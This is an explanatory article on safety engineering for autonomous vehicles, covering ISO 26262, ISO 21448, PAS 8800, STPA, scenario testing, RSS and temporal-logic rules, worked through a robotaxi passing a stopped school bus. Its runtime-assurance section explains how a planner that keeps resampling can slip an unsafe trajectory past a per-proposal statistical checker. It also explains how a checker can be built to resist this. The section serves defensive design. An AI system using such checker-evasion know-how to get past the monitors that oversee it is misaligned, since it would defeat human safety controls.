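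When a fault occurs, a lane-keeping feature can warn the driver and stop steering, but a robotaxi on a freeway has to keep driving until it reaches a safe stop. Engineers call that stop a minimal-risk condition, and the vehicle needs enough redundancy to reach it after any single fault.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) proposes replacing the driver's reactions with Transferability. This is the ability to pass control from the main driving function to a dedicated fallback and reach a safe stop within the fault-tolerant time interval, without creating new hazards. That interval is roughly how long a fault can last before it leads to a hazardous event.

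Developers would measure how quickly the fallback starts, how often it succeeds and where the vehicle ends up. They would do this by deliberately introducing faults in tests, and would report the results separately for each type of fault and each part of the ODD. The results would put a vehicle in one of four classes, where a lower number is better:

| Class | Fallback |
|---|---|
| T0 | Full redundancy, with no interruption to the fallback function |
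| T1 | Reliable but degraded, such as reaching the shoulder |
| T2 | Partial or uncertain, perhaps only a stop in the lane |
| T3 | None defined or achievable |

The class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, so a few good runs aren't enough. By the same 3/*n* rule used for crash-free miles, 300 fault tests without a failure would support a success rate of at least 99% at 95% confidence. Supporting 99.9% would take about 3,000 such tests.

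A fallback that works as designed on some roads may not work on others. Shinde and colleagues define this gap as Δ*T* = *T*(achievable) − *T*(designed). Suppose engineers design a truck to pull onto the shoulder (T1) after losing its front camera. Where barriers close off the shoulder, tests show that the truck can only stop in its lane (T2). The gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so the developer would have to qualify the claim, test further or exclude such roads from the ODD. If the gap were 2 or more, the claim would be invalid for those conditions until the developer changed the design or the ODD.

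This question is more useful for a driverless vehicle than asking what an imaginary driver would do. But the proposal contains no test results, and its thresholds still need calibration. Its effect on the ASIL is also unclear. Shinde and colleagues combine Transferability with Predictability, a measure of how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle, to get a new controllability class. They say this class supplements the official one and should not be used to relax an ASIL, but they also use it in the ASIL table, where a better class corresponds to a lower ASIL.

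### When the system doesn't notice its mistake

In this scheme, a fallback starts when the main driving function fails or the vehicle leaves its ODD. A car that confidently drives past a stopped bus on an ordinary street meets neither condition. Even a T0 fallback, with duplicate brakes, steering and computers ready to stop the car, would not start.

Shinde and colleagues include detection time in the evidence that developers must record, so testers could in principle count an undetected wrong decision as a failed transfer. The overall success rate would then be the chance of detecting a wrong decision multiplied by the chance of stopping safely once it is detected. A vehicle that detected 5% of its wrong decisions and stopped safely in 99% of those cases would succeed about 5% of the time, and improving the fallback to 99.9% would make almost no difference.

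However, fault tests are poorly suited to measuring that 5%. A tester can unplug a camera and know exactly when the fault began. To test for bad judgment, the tester needs scenes that the system misjudges, and the vehicle needs a way to recognize a bad decision without relying on the judgment that produced it.

A fallback can also do harm if the car has misread the scene, as happened when the Cruise car pulled over in San Francisco. Asking a person for help can fail too, as it did with the Waymo in Austin on January 12.

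### Functional and nominal safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguished functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from what they called nominal safety, which concerns whether the vehicle makes safe decisions when its hardware and software are free of errors. A vehicle with perfect functional safety could still crash because of "bad logic in the code", so they called functional safety necessary but not sufficient.

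A bug can be hard to distinguish from bad logic. If a programmer types the wrong sign and the car speeds up instead of slowing down, the error is a bug because the code departs from the design. If the designers ranked making way for other vehicles above waiting for a school bus, the logic is bad even though the code may match the design. In a neural network, no programmer wrote the line of code that made the car pass the bus, so there may be no design at that level to compare the car's behavior with.

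Defenders of ISO 26262 can fairly say that it was never meant to cover wrong driving decisions. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) states in its scope that it "does not address the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems. The criticism therefore applies to anyone who presents compliance as evidence of good driving decisions, not to the standard itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' statement that no standard existed for nominal safety is also out of date, because ISO has since published ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers functions that work as built but are inadequate.

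Developers still need ISO 26262 when they focus on decisions. Corrupted memory or a frozen camera image can make a sound decision system choose badly. A correct decision to stop is useless if the brakes fail, and any separate check on the decision system also needs working hardware. These faults matter more than in an ordinary car because there is no driver to compensate for them.

ISO 26262 may already cover bad decisions as systematic failures, though this is harder to settle. The standard applies to random hardware failures and to systematic failures, which come from mistakes in development. Schildbach lists wrong requirements among the usual sources of software errors. On this reading, a missing or badly ranked rule about school buses is a systematic fault that the standard's requirements reviews and tests should have caught. Waymo's recall remedy changed the software's priorities, which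 does look like correcting a requirement.

The introduction to the later ISO 21448, however, distinguishes hazards due to failures from hazards due to "insufficiencies of specification" (ISO, 2022), and a missing rule fits the second description better. For a handwritten rule, this distinction makes little practical difference, because engineers would correct the same requirement under either standard.

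With a learned system, engineers can write down a rule about school buses, train a network on examples and see it pass every test, and the network may still break the rule in a scene they didn't test. There would then be no missing requirement or coding mistake to find. Schildbach notes that engineers have difficulty enforcing or verifying safety goals for machine-learning algorithms, and warns that the number of requirements for an automated vehicle "may even become infinite". Treating bad decisions as systematic faults therefore works best for rules that engineers already know and can test thoroughly. It helps less with situations nobody thought of and with judgments a network learned from data.

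### Starting from the vehicle's behavior

Analysts can avoid much of this dispute by leaving the cause until later. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper from the Technical University of Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz and the truck maker MAN. Analysts would first decide which behavior is hazardous in a given situation and set safety goals for it, then look for possible causes, such as electronic faults, sensor limits, gaps in the specification or weaknesses in a trained model. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* also starts from hazardous behavior, whatever its cause.

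With this approach, driving past a stopped school bus is listed as a hazard whether the cause is a short circuit, a hand-coded priority or a learned prediction. That would suit the Waymo recall, where the public record doesn't establish which kind of cause was responsible.

Nolte and colleagues analyze a hypothetical case in which a car approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behavior is staying in the lane at a speed that leaves too little time to brake. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The analysts find that the car can't predict what a hidden pedestrian will do because nobody specified that hidden areas may contain pedestrians. The remedy is to represent such areas in the car's model of its surroundings and require the car to respond to them. If the system uses machine learning, its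 training data must also include labeled hidden areas.

Up to that last step, the analysis would be the same for a handwritten planner. Nolte and colleagues use this to answer safety researcher Philip Koopman's claim that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the traditional sequence in which engineers refine requirements step by step and then test against each of them. They reply that much of the difficulty comes from the open world. No matter how engineers build the software, they can't foresee every situation, safe behavior is hard to define, and vehicles need monitoring after release.

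They do accept that AI adds its own problems. A trained model may have too many interacting parameters for engineers to follow how it reaches an output. Small changes in input can cause large changes in behavior. Developers also have to argue that the training data was adequate, which they don't have to do for handwritten rules.

Uber's deliberate braking delay supports their main point, because it shows that a system can behave badly without having learned its behavior. But the hidden pedestrian case shows that a learned model is much harder to fix. Engineers who add a rule to a handwritten planner can check that the planner applies it. If they add labeled hidden areas to a model's training data, the model may learn to recognize those areas without learning to slow down for them. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that research is still needed to connect a model's performance scores to the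 safety of the whole vehicle.

They also leave the risk rating out of their example because they consider the exact numbers irrelevant to its purpose. Starting from behavior puts a wrong decision on the list of hazards, but analysts who then rate it under ISO 26262 would still have the same trouble with exposure and controllability.

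## Hazard analysis for decisions that are wrong without a fault

Once analysts have listed "drives past a stopped school bus" as a hazard, they need a way to find what could cause it when every part works. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, provides a vocabulary and a process for finding such causes in systems from Level 1 to Level 5. The standard uses ISO 26262's definition of a hazard but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" (ISO, 2022), so a vehicle's behavior can be a source of harm even if it matches the design exactly.

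### How a working system becomes dangerous

A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or in what the system can technically do. Engineers may have left an uncommon road sign out of the specification, for example, or a camera may have too short a range. The weakness does no harm until a specific condition in the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it and causes the vehicle to behave hazardously.

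In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a highway sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy in telling signs from vehicles. The triggering condition is whatever made it misidentify this sign, and the hazardous behavior is the braking. Whether anybody gets hurt depends on the rest of the scenario, such as whether a truck is following closely, and on whether the people involved can regain control.

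Waymo's account of its school-bus recall fits this pattern, but with two weaknesses instead of one: the priority given to making way and the changed predictions. The priority feature existed before the problem appeared, so the car apparently drove off only because both weaknesses were present. ISO 21448 calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

ISO 21448 accepts that the functional insufficiencies behind a bad decision could be interpreted as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already covers. It keeps the countermeasures separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 also covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions, so the wrong answer that a remote agent gave a Waymo in Austin belongs in the same analysis as the car's own choices.

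### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. For the school bus, they might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car waits behind a bus on a straight road, as it did in tests | Area 2: the car pulls out in front of a bus when it arrives from a side street, as engineers have found |
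| Unknown | Area 4: a bus in an unusual color, which nobody has tested but which would cause no trouble | Area 3: a combination nobody has thought of, in which the car would drive off |

For known hazardous scenarios, engineers can change the design or restrict the function, for example by keeping cars off the road while children travel to school, as the Austin district wanted. They can also hand control to a driver, but a robotaxi has no driver. They then verify sensing, planning and actuation separately before testing the whole system.

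Developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios through long road trials, randomized simulation and, after release, fleet monitoring. Each discovery moves a scenario into the known hazardous area, where engineers can work on it. Developers aim to make the known and unknown hazardous areas small enough that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion.

Suppose a developer accepts at most one wrongful pass per 100,000 stopped buses. By the 3/*n* rule, validation would need about 300,000 encounters without a wrongful pass. At one stopped bus per 50 hours of driving, that would take 15 million hours, so the developer would have to simulate most of the encounters.

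The developer would also have to justify the figure of one in 100,000. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), a report on a seminar of safety and machine-learning specialists, says that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on how much remaining risk is acceptable. It also calls the standard "notoriously ambiguous" for assessing machine learning.

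### What ISO has added for AI

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. Its definition of an AI system covers only items or elements that use at least one AI model, which, as Nolte and colleagues point out, is narrower than the definition in the EU's AI Act.

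Its main contribution to hazard analysis is a causal model that links a condition on the road to an error in the AI system and then to the vehicle's behavior. Suppose a network's training data contains few images of school buses from an oblique angle. A bus standing at that angle is the triggering condition, and the network's output of "stop arm retracted" is the AI error. If the planner relies on that output alone, the car drives off. If the planner also receives a report of flashing lights, the car may stay where it is, in which case the error does no harm.

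Developers can intervene at each link of this chain. They can add images to the training data, limit how often the network may misread a stop arm, or change the planner so that one wrong output is not enough to let the car proceed. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs for such requirements, including weaknesses discovered after release.

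PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis to vehicle-level work. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. In the bus example, the tolerable rate of misread stop arms depends on how the planner uses the stop-arm readings. An end-to-end network may have no stop-arm output that engineers could assign a rate to.

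ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the whole driving system at Levels 3 and 4. It addresses acceptance criteria, design, verification, validation and operation, and defines the safety case that should connect them. An annex applies the PAS 8800 approach to automated driving. The document also covers what the driving system needs from outside, such as instructions for first responders and the organization of a robotaxi service. A requirement to wait for a school bus could therefore include duties for remote staff. However, the document exempts systems that were in operation or under development before its publication in April 2025, which would seem to include much of Waymo's system.

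ISO is revising all three documents:

- ISO 21448: work on a second edition reached the working-draft stage on July 3, 2026, according to the project record for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.
- ISO/PAS 8800: ISO marked it for revision on February 10, 2026, and is turning it into a series. On October 7 it registered ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. A separate report on applying PAS 8800 to automotive use cases began in June.
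- ISO/TS 5083: ISO marked it for revision on December 1, 2025, seven months after publishing it.

The current documents offer less help with learned planning. ISO 21448 has clauses on weaknesses in planning algorithms and on verifying them, but a planner is harder to check than a detector because several plans may be acceptable in the same scene, while a detector either missed the bus or didn't. The scope of PAS 8800 states that it "does not focus on the details of any specific AI methods", and ISO names deep neural networks as an example. Its detailed procedure for deriving requirements is for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, but models such as Alpamayo 1.5 are also trained with reinforcement learning. The planned Part 2 is meant as a foundation for later parts on specific methods.

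Language models add the problem of value alignment, or getting a model to pursue what people want from it. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) notes that PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on this, and judges the solutions in both PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 to be incomplete for language models in vehicles. The section on "alignment of intention" took up less than a page in an August 2024 draft of PAS 8800.

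### Analyzing "remain stopped for a school bus"

Engineers still need a method for finding the weaknesses and triggering conditions. One candidate is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT. It treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not a part has failed. The draft of PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) includes an STPA example with four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the causal scenarios behind them. The invented example below applies these steps to a robotaxi's decision to stay stopped for a school bus.

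The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, here death and injury. Two hazards could lead to these losses. The car could move through the area where children cross, or it could stand where another vehicle might hit it or where it blocks an ambulance.

Next, they draw the control structure. The decision system sends a "remain stopped" command to the controller, which holds the brakes. Cameras and detectors return information about the bus, its signals and nearby people. A remote agent can answer the decision system's queries, and the bus driver operates the lights and stop arm. The decision system combines what it receives into a process model, STPA's term for a controller's internal representation of the situation. This model must include whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus, whether its signals are on and where the children are.

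The analysts then work through the ways in which the command could be unsafe:

- Not given: the car has stopped behind another vehicle near the bus. That vehicle leaves, and the decision system issues no command to stay while the bus's signals are on.
- Given when it shouldn't be: the decision system holds the car on a railroad crossing or in front of an ambulance.
- Mistimed: the command comes only after the car has rolled into the children's path.
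- Cut short: the decision system releases the car while the stop arm is still out or a child is still in the road.
- Applied too long: the car stays put after the bus has left, in a lane where drivers behind don't expect a stationary vehicle.

The railroad crossing and the ambulance show why "always stay stopped" would be a poor requirement. Waymo's feature for making way addressed a real hazard, but the software applied it in the wrong situation.

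In the last step, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. The table lists loss scenarios for the command that ends too soon. The time limits are illustrative.

| Loss scenario | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A truck hides the bus. The model receives only the last 0.4 seconds of images, so its input no longer shows a bus | Keep a record of an active school bus for 60 seconds after losing sight of it | Hide the bus for 1, 5 and 20 seconds. The car must not move |
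| The stop arm is edge-on to the camera, and the system treats an arm it can't detect as retracted | Release the car only after detecting that the lights are off and the arm is in | Change the viewing angle in 5-degree steps with the arm out |
| The system predicts that the bus is about to leave and that the car is in its way | Never release the car to make way for the bus while its signals are on | Replace the prediction with "bus departing" while the signals stay on |
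| A remote agent wrongly reports that the signals are off | Do not release the car on a remote answer that contradicts a detection from the last 60 seconds | Send wrong answers at different moments |
| The signals go off, but a child turns back for a dropped bag | Release the car only when nobody is in or about to enter its path | Have a child reappear 0.5 to 3 seconds after the arm retracts |

All of these scenarios can occur without a broken part, though the same analysis would also find a leaking brake. The requirements can conflict. If the bus drives away while the truck is blocking the car's view of it, the 60-second record could keep the car stopped in traffic, which is one of the other unsafe actions. The analysts would therefore have to repeat the analysis with the new requirements in place.

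With a modular pipeline, testers can run the third test by overwriting the predictor's output. An end-to-end network may have no separate prediction to overwrite. Testers would then have to construct scenes that make the network act as if the bus were leaving, and they couldn't be sure they had succeeded. Engineers would also have to train the network to meet the requirement or enforce it outside the network.

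STPA doesn't estimate how often a loss scenario will occur, and its results depend on which scenarios the analysts think of. Three of the five scenarios in the table are based on Waymo's record, and an analysis done before the recall might have missed some of them.

### Putting numbers on a braking error

MoSAFE, a model-based method for carrying out the hazard and cause analyses in ISO 21448, produces numerical requirements. In its published case study, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s and should brake gently, at 1 m/s², to stop 5 meters short. The hazardous behavior is an interruption in braking, during which the car accelerates at up to 1 m/s². Afterwards it can brake at up to 8 m/s².

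The shortest interruption that could cause a collision follows from simple mechanics. Say the interruption starts when the car has slowed to speed *v* and lasts *τ* seconds. At the start, the car is *v*²/2 + 5 meters from the other vehicle. It covers *vτ* + *τ*²/2 meters during the interruption, then needs (*v* + *τ*)²/16 meters to stop. It only just avoids a collision if

*v*²/2 + 5 − *vτ* − *τ*²/2 = (*v* + *τ*)²/16.

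The value of *v* that leaves the least room is 9*τ*/7. Substituting it gives *τ* = √(35/9), or 1.97 seconds, the threshold in the case study. At this worst moment, the car is moving at only 2.5 meters per second and is about 8 meters from the other vehicle. At the start of the approach, it could go almost 7 seconds without braking and still stop in time.

In the case study, the interruption happens because a neural network fails to detect the stationary vehicle. With ten detections a second and an approach lasting up to 15 seconds, a collision requires at least 19 misses out of 150. Developers can therefore limit how often the network misses 19 or more times in one approach. An overall miss rate is a worse target because it doesn't distinguish scattered, harmless misses from a dangerous run of them.

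MoSAFE was tested with a real driving software stack in a detailed simulator. After its equations were adjusted to match that software, the method predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe. In 100 simulations at each number of misses from 23 to 27, there were no collisions with 23 misses, collisions in 17% of runs with 24, and collisions in every run with 27. The prediction was cautious mainly because the method assumed stronger acceleration during the interruption than the simulated car produced.

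This calculation can work backward from the vehicle's behavior to the detector because the braking rule between them is a short formula. If a neural network decided when to brake, engineers would have no such formula, and the calculation would stop at the component whose decisions are in question. For neural networks, MoSAFE instead relies on tests that measure how often dangerous errors occur in each class of conditions, such as fog or an unusual vehicle type.

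ISO 21448 requires developers to identify triggering conditions, but a network may miss a vehicle because of something in the background that nobody can name. Developers can still measure how often it misses vehicles in fog without knowing the cause, though they can't work out from that rate how to fix the problem.

### Testing with scenarios

Scenario-based testing checks whether the system behaves acceptably in situations that testers choose or generate. Testers usually start with the results of the hazard analysis, add scenarios from crash databases and recorded drives, and then vary the details. A school-bus scenario might have eight parameters, such as viewing angle, light level and traffic, with five values each, which makes 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. The 500 MoSAFE simulations took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, or 54 seconds each. At that speed, running every combination once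 would take 244 days.

Pairwise testing cuts the number of combinations to test to a few dozen by requiring only that each pair of values occur together at least once. It would combine every light level with every viewing angle, but might never combine darkness, a side-street approach and a passing truck in the same test.

Search methods use earlier results to choose the next test. If the car creeps forward at one viewing angle, the program tries similar angles. This can find failures quickly, but the share of these tests that fail doesn't show how often the car would fail on the road. To compare the result with an acceptance criterion, testers also need to know how common each scenario is.

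Developers are also using AI to produce unusual scenarios. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), PAS 8800 requires synthetic edge cases but doesn't prescribe how to generate them. However, Troubitsyna and colleagues warn that tests derived from a specification have the same gaps as the specification. They also point out that testers need an oracle, a way to determine whether the behavior in a test was correct. For the school bus, the oracle can be a simple rule that the car must not move while the stop arm is out. An oracle for how much room to leave a cyclist is harder to define.

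Testers also have to decide whether the system's choices will affect what happens next in the test. In log replay, they feed the system recorded sensor data and compare its planned trajectory with the recorded vehicle's. The images are real, but they don't change with the system's output. If the original driver waited 40 seconds for a bus, every image from that wait shows the view from a stationary car. A system that would have crept forward never receives the view from its new position, so the test can't show whether it would have stopped again or kept going.

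In closed-loop simulation, the simulator moves the ego vehicle according to the system's output and generates new sensor data from the new position. Small errors can then accumulate, and the simulated bus driver or children can react. Some simulators move the ego vehicle freely but replay everyone else's recorded movements, so another car may drive into the ego vehicle if it stops earlier than it did in the recording. The difference between simulators and recorded scenes may partly explain the conflicting results on whether Alpamayo's reasoning traces affect its driving.

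Closed-loop results are only useful if the real vehicle would behave the same way. Developers check this by running matching tests in the simulator and on a track. The MoSAFE simulator included a detailed model of a 2015 Lincoln MKZ, and track tests had shown that the simulated car's speed while braking closely resembled the real one's. This is good evidence about stopping distances, but developers would need a separate comparison to show that a camera-based network responds to a computer-generated stop arm as it would to a real one.

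Even perfect agreement in such a comparison would have limited value for assessing rare failures. If the simulator and the real car gave the same result in 60 matched tests, the 3/*n* rule would put the true rate of disagreement below 5%, with 95% confidence. A developer trying to show fewer than one wrongful pass in 100,000 needs much stronger evidence, because the simulator could be wrong in the few cases where the real car would drive off.

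### Scenarios nobody has listed

No selection method can guarantee that testers have found every dangerous scenario. Troubitsyna and colleagues regard "unknown unknowns" as unavoidable for autonomous systems in the real world and warn that lack of knowledge can lead to unjustified confidence.

Developers can at least use the Good–Turing method to estimate how often a fleet will meet new triggering conditions. If *N*₁ conditions have each appeared exactly once in *n* miles of driving, the fleet should meet new ones at a rate of about *N*₁/*n* per mile. With 120 such conditions in 2 million miles, that would be about one new condition every 17,000 miles. The estimate assumes that the roads and software stay the same and that somebody notices each event. The second assumption is doubtful for violations that cause no collision.

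Finding and fixing problems may also reduce the risk only slowly if it is spread across many rare triggering conditions. A fleet would meet a triggering condition every 1,000 miles on average whether there were ten that each occurred once in 10,000 miles or 10,000 that each occurred once in 10 million miles. Fixing one condition would remove a tenth of these encounters in the first case, but only a ten-thousandth in the second.

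A software release can also make a scenario dangerous again after engineers have dealt with it, as apparently happened with Waymo and stopped school buses. Test results apply only to the software version tested, so developers need to rerun the known scenarios for each release, including scenarios that seem unrelated to the change.

When developers can't find or fix the cause in time, they can narrow the ODD, as Waymo did by keeping its cars off freeways in November 2026. This prevents freeway incidents even if no one has identified the triggering conditions, but the developer has to know which roads to avoid. It works less well for problems with school buses, which stop on ordinary streets throughout a robotaxi's service area.

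## Rules that check a planned trajectory before it is driven

Testing can't cover every scenario, so developers can also add a checker to the vehicle that examines each trajectory just before the controller receives it. The checker only needs to recognize trajectories that break certain rules, and those rules can be simple enough for engineers to verify even if the planner is a neural network with billions of parameters.

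### Planner, checker and fallback

Control engineers developed this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components. A high-performance controller does the normal work but is not guaranteed to be safe. A much simpler safe controller can halt the machine or carry out some other basic maneuver. A monitor decides which controller to use.

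In an automated vehicle that uses the Simplex architecture, the learned planner serves as the high-performance controller. The monitor, or checker, accepts or rejects each trajectory the planner proposes. If it rejects one, the fallback takes over, for example by braking in the lane. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, recommends Simplex as a complement to testing and verification because engineers can't yet completely verify realistic systems with learned components.

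If the arrangement works, the safety argument depends on the checker and the fallback, so developers can retrain the planner without redoing it. This would help a fleet like Waymo's, where a software release changed how the cars responded to school buses.

### What has to be true of the checker

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when the guarantee holds for any planner, even one designed to defeat the checker. Their conditions amount to these:

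- The planner has no other way to reach the brakes and steering. A checker that skips its test whenever the planner reports high confidence fails this condition, because an overconfident planner would then drive unchecked.
- Every trajectory that the checker would accept is safe and leaves the fallback able to work. A car speeding toward a stopped bus may hit nothing in the next tenth of a second but lose the room it needs to brake.
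- Engineers have shown in advance that the fallback keeps the car safe whenever it may have to take over.
- The checker's estimate of the surroundings includes the true situation. If it puts a cyclist 20 to 22 meters away, the cyclist must really be within that range.

The checker's estimate and the fallback can both fail, so Wan and colleagues add the probabilities of the two failures. If the checker is deterministic, the probability of a safety violation during a trip is at most Γ + *η*, where Γ is the probability that the true situation ever falls outside the checker's estimate and *η* is the probability that the argument made in advance for the fallback fails. Neither term depends on the planner, so a poor planner triggers the fallback more often without raising this bound.

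A checker that applies a statistical test to each proposal separately can lose this guarantee. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe trajectories, and the planner keeps proposing unsafe ones until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance of accepting one within *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. This matters for models such as Alpamayo, which can generate many trajectories for one scene. The checker can fix this by computing the whole set of acceptable trajectories first, then testing whether the proposal belongs to it.

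The sensors set another limit. Take two situations that call for different decisions, such as a stop arm that is out and one that is retracted. Let *α* be the chance of wrongly letting the car go when the arm is out, *β* the chance of wrongly holding it when the arm is in, and *δ* a measure of how different the sensor data are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Wan and colleagues prove that

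*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

Suppose the arm is edge-on to the camera, so that *δ* is only 0.1. A checker that lets the car go in 95% of cases where the arm is in must also let it go in at least 85% of cases where the arm is out. No algorithm can avoid this with the same data. The car has to wait, which is safe in both cases, or get a better view.

### Deriving a safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known set of rules for such a checker. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed it in the paper that also introduced nominal safety. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, starting from five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, remember that "right-of-way is given, not taken", be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. RSS is meant to keep a car from causing crashes,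 but it can't keep the car out of every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a highway can't stop the others from hitting it.

The RSS rule against hitting someone from behind requires a minimum gap, based on a worst case. In that case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at *B*. The car behind has a response time *ρ*, during which it may accelerate at *a*. It then brakes at only *b*, the least braking the rule requires of it.

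Call the rear car's speed *v*₁ and the front car's speed *v*₂. During the response time, the rear car travels *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v*₁ + *aρ*. A car braking steadily from speed *v* at rate *b* needs *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so the minimum gap is

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds match, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

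Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 meters while responding, reaches 21.5 m/s, and needs another 57.8 meters to stop. The front car stops in 25 meters. The minimum gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 meters, or about 2.2 seconds at 20 m/s.

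If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold and the front car doesn't reverse. A checker can apply the rule to each nearby car separately and enforce the strictest resulting acceleration limit.

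The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 68.2 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 62.6 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 14.3 m |

A developer could cut the following distance by two thirds by committing its car to brake harder, but the car could not brake that hard on ice. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would make the rule safer but would keep the rear car so far back that it obstructed traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the braking rates that the rule assumes for both cars.

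### Setting the assumptions

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions developers must make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behavior of other road users in common scenarios. According to an overview by IEEE (2022), a car following another must allow for the car in front braking at up to some maximum rate. A car passing a cyclist must allow for the cyclist moving sideways, up to some maximum speed and acceleration, and for the cyclist's response time. Other scenarios cover people crossing the road and road users hidden behind a bus or a building.

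The overview gives no numbers for the limits, only symbols. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding and validating the numbers, according to the IEEE working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. Few numbers had official backing when IEEE prepared the overview. German rules let a system assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would add five meters to the gap in the example. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping counts any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency maneuver.

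Choosing limits for pedestrians is harder. IEEE's literature review found top speeds of 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory and 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the best sprinters, for people running into the road. A car would barely move if it assumed that someone could run out at the higher speed from behind every parked van, but if it assumed walking speed it would be unprepared for a running child.

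The standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. For example, a car can make every required assumption about the cyclists it detects and still hit a cyclist it failed to detect.

### How a plan can satisfy RSS and pass a stopped bus

Suppose a school bus has stopped with its stop arm out, the opposite lane is empty and nobody is in the road. The planner proposes to pass the bus on the left at 30 km/h, with 1.5 meters of side clearance. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The car keeps clear of the stopped bus sideways, so the plan can satisfy the distance rules throughout.

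The RSS rule about limited visibility might make the car slow down near a stopped school bus, since the bus could be hiding a child. But passing slowly is still illegal. The RSS formulas don't represent flashing lights or a stop arm, because RSS deals with who would be responsible for a collision, and here there is none. To make the car wait, developers have to add a rule about what the bus's signals mean.

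### Writing traffic law as logic

Engineers often write these rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false statements. A program can then test a trajectory against each rule step by step.

Take a simplified rule for a car that has stopped for a school bus. Let *B* mean that the bus is stopped with its signals on, *S* that the ego vehicle is stationary, *D* that a barrier divides the road between them, and *P* that a police officer is waving the ego vehicle on. The rule is

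**G**((*B* ∧ *S* ∧ ¬*D*) → (*S* **W** (¬*B* ∨ *P*))).

**G** means "at every step", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", ¬ "not" and → "implies". The formula requires that whenever the car is stationary near a bus with its signals on, on a road without a dividing barrier, it stays stationary until the signals turn off or an officer waves it on. The Atlanta Waymo would have violated this rule at the first step in which it moved, whatever its software predicted about other vehicles.

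**W** is a weak "until", which also allows the car to stay put to the end of the trajectory. With the ordinary "until", the signals would have to turn off before the trajectory ended, so a 6.4-second plan to wait behind a bus would count as a violation. A car that never stopped would satisfy the formula, because *S* would never be true, so a separate rule has to require the stop.

*SanDRA* (2025) uses formulas of this kind, including the German rule on safe distance, to verify driving decisions that a language model proposes. It applies the rules during verification because the model might interpret them ambiguously if they were in its prompt.

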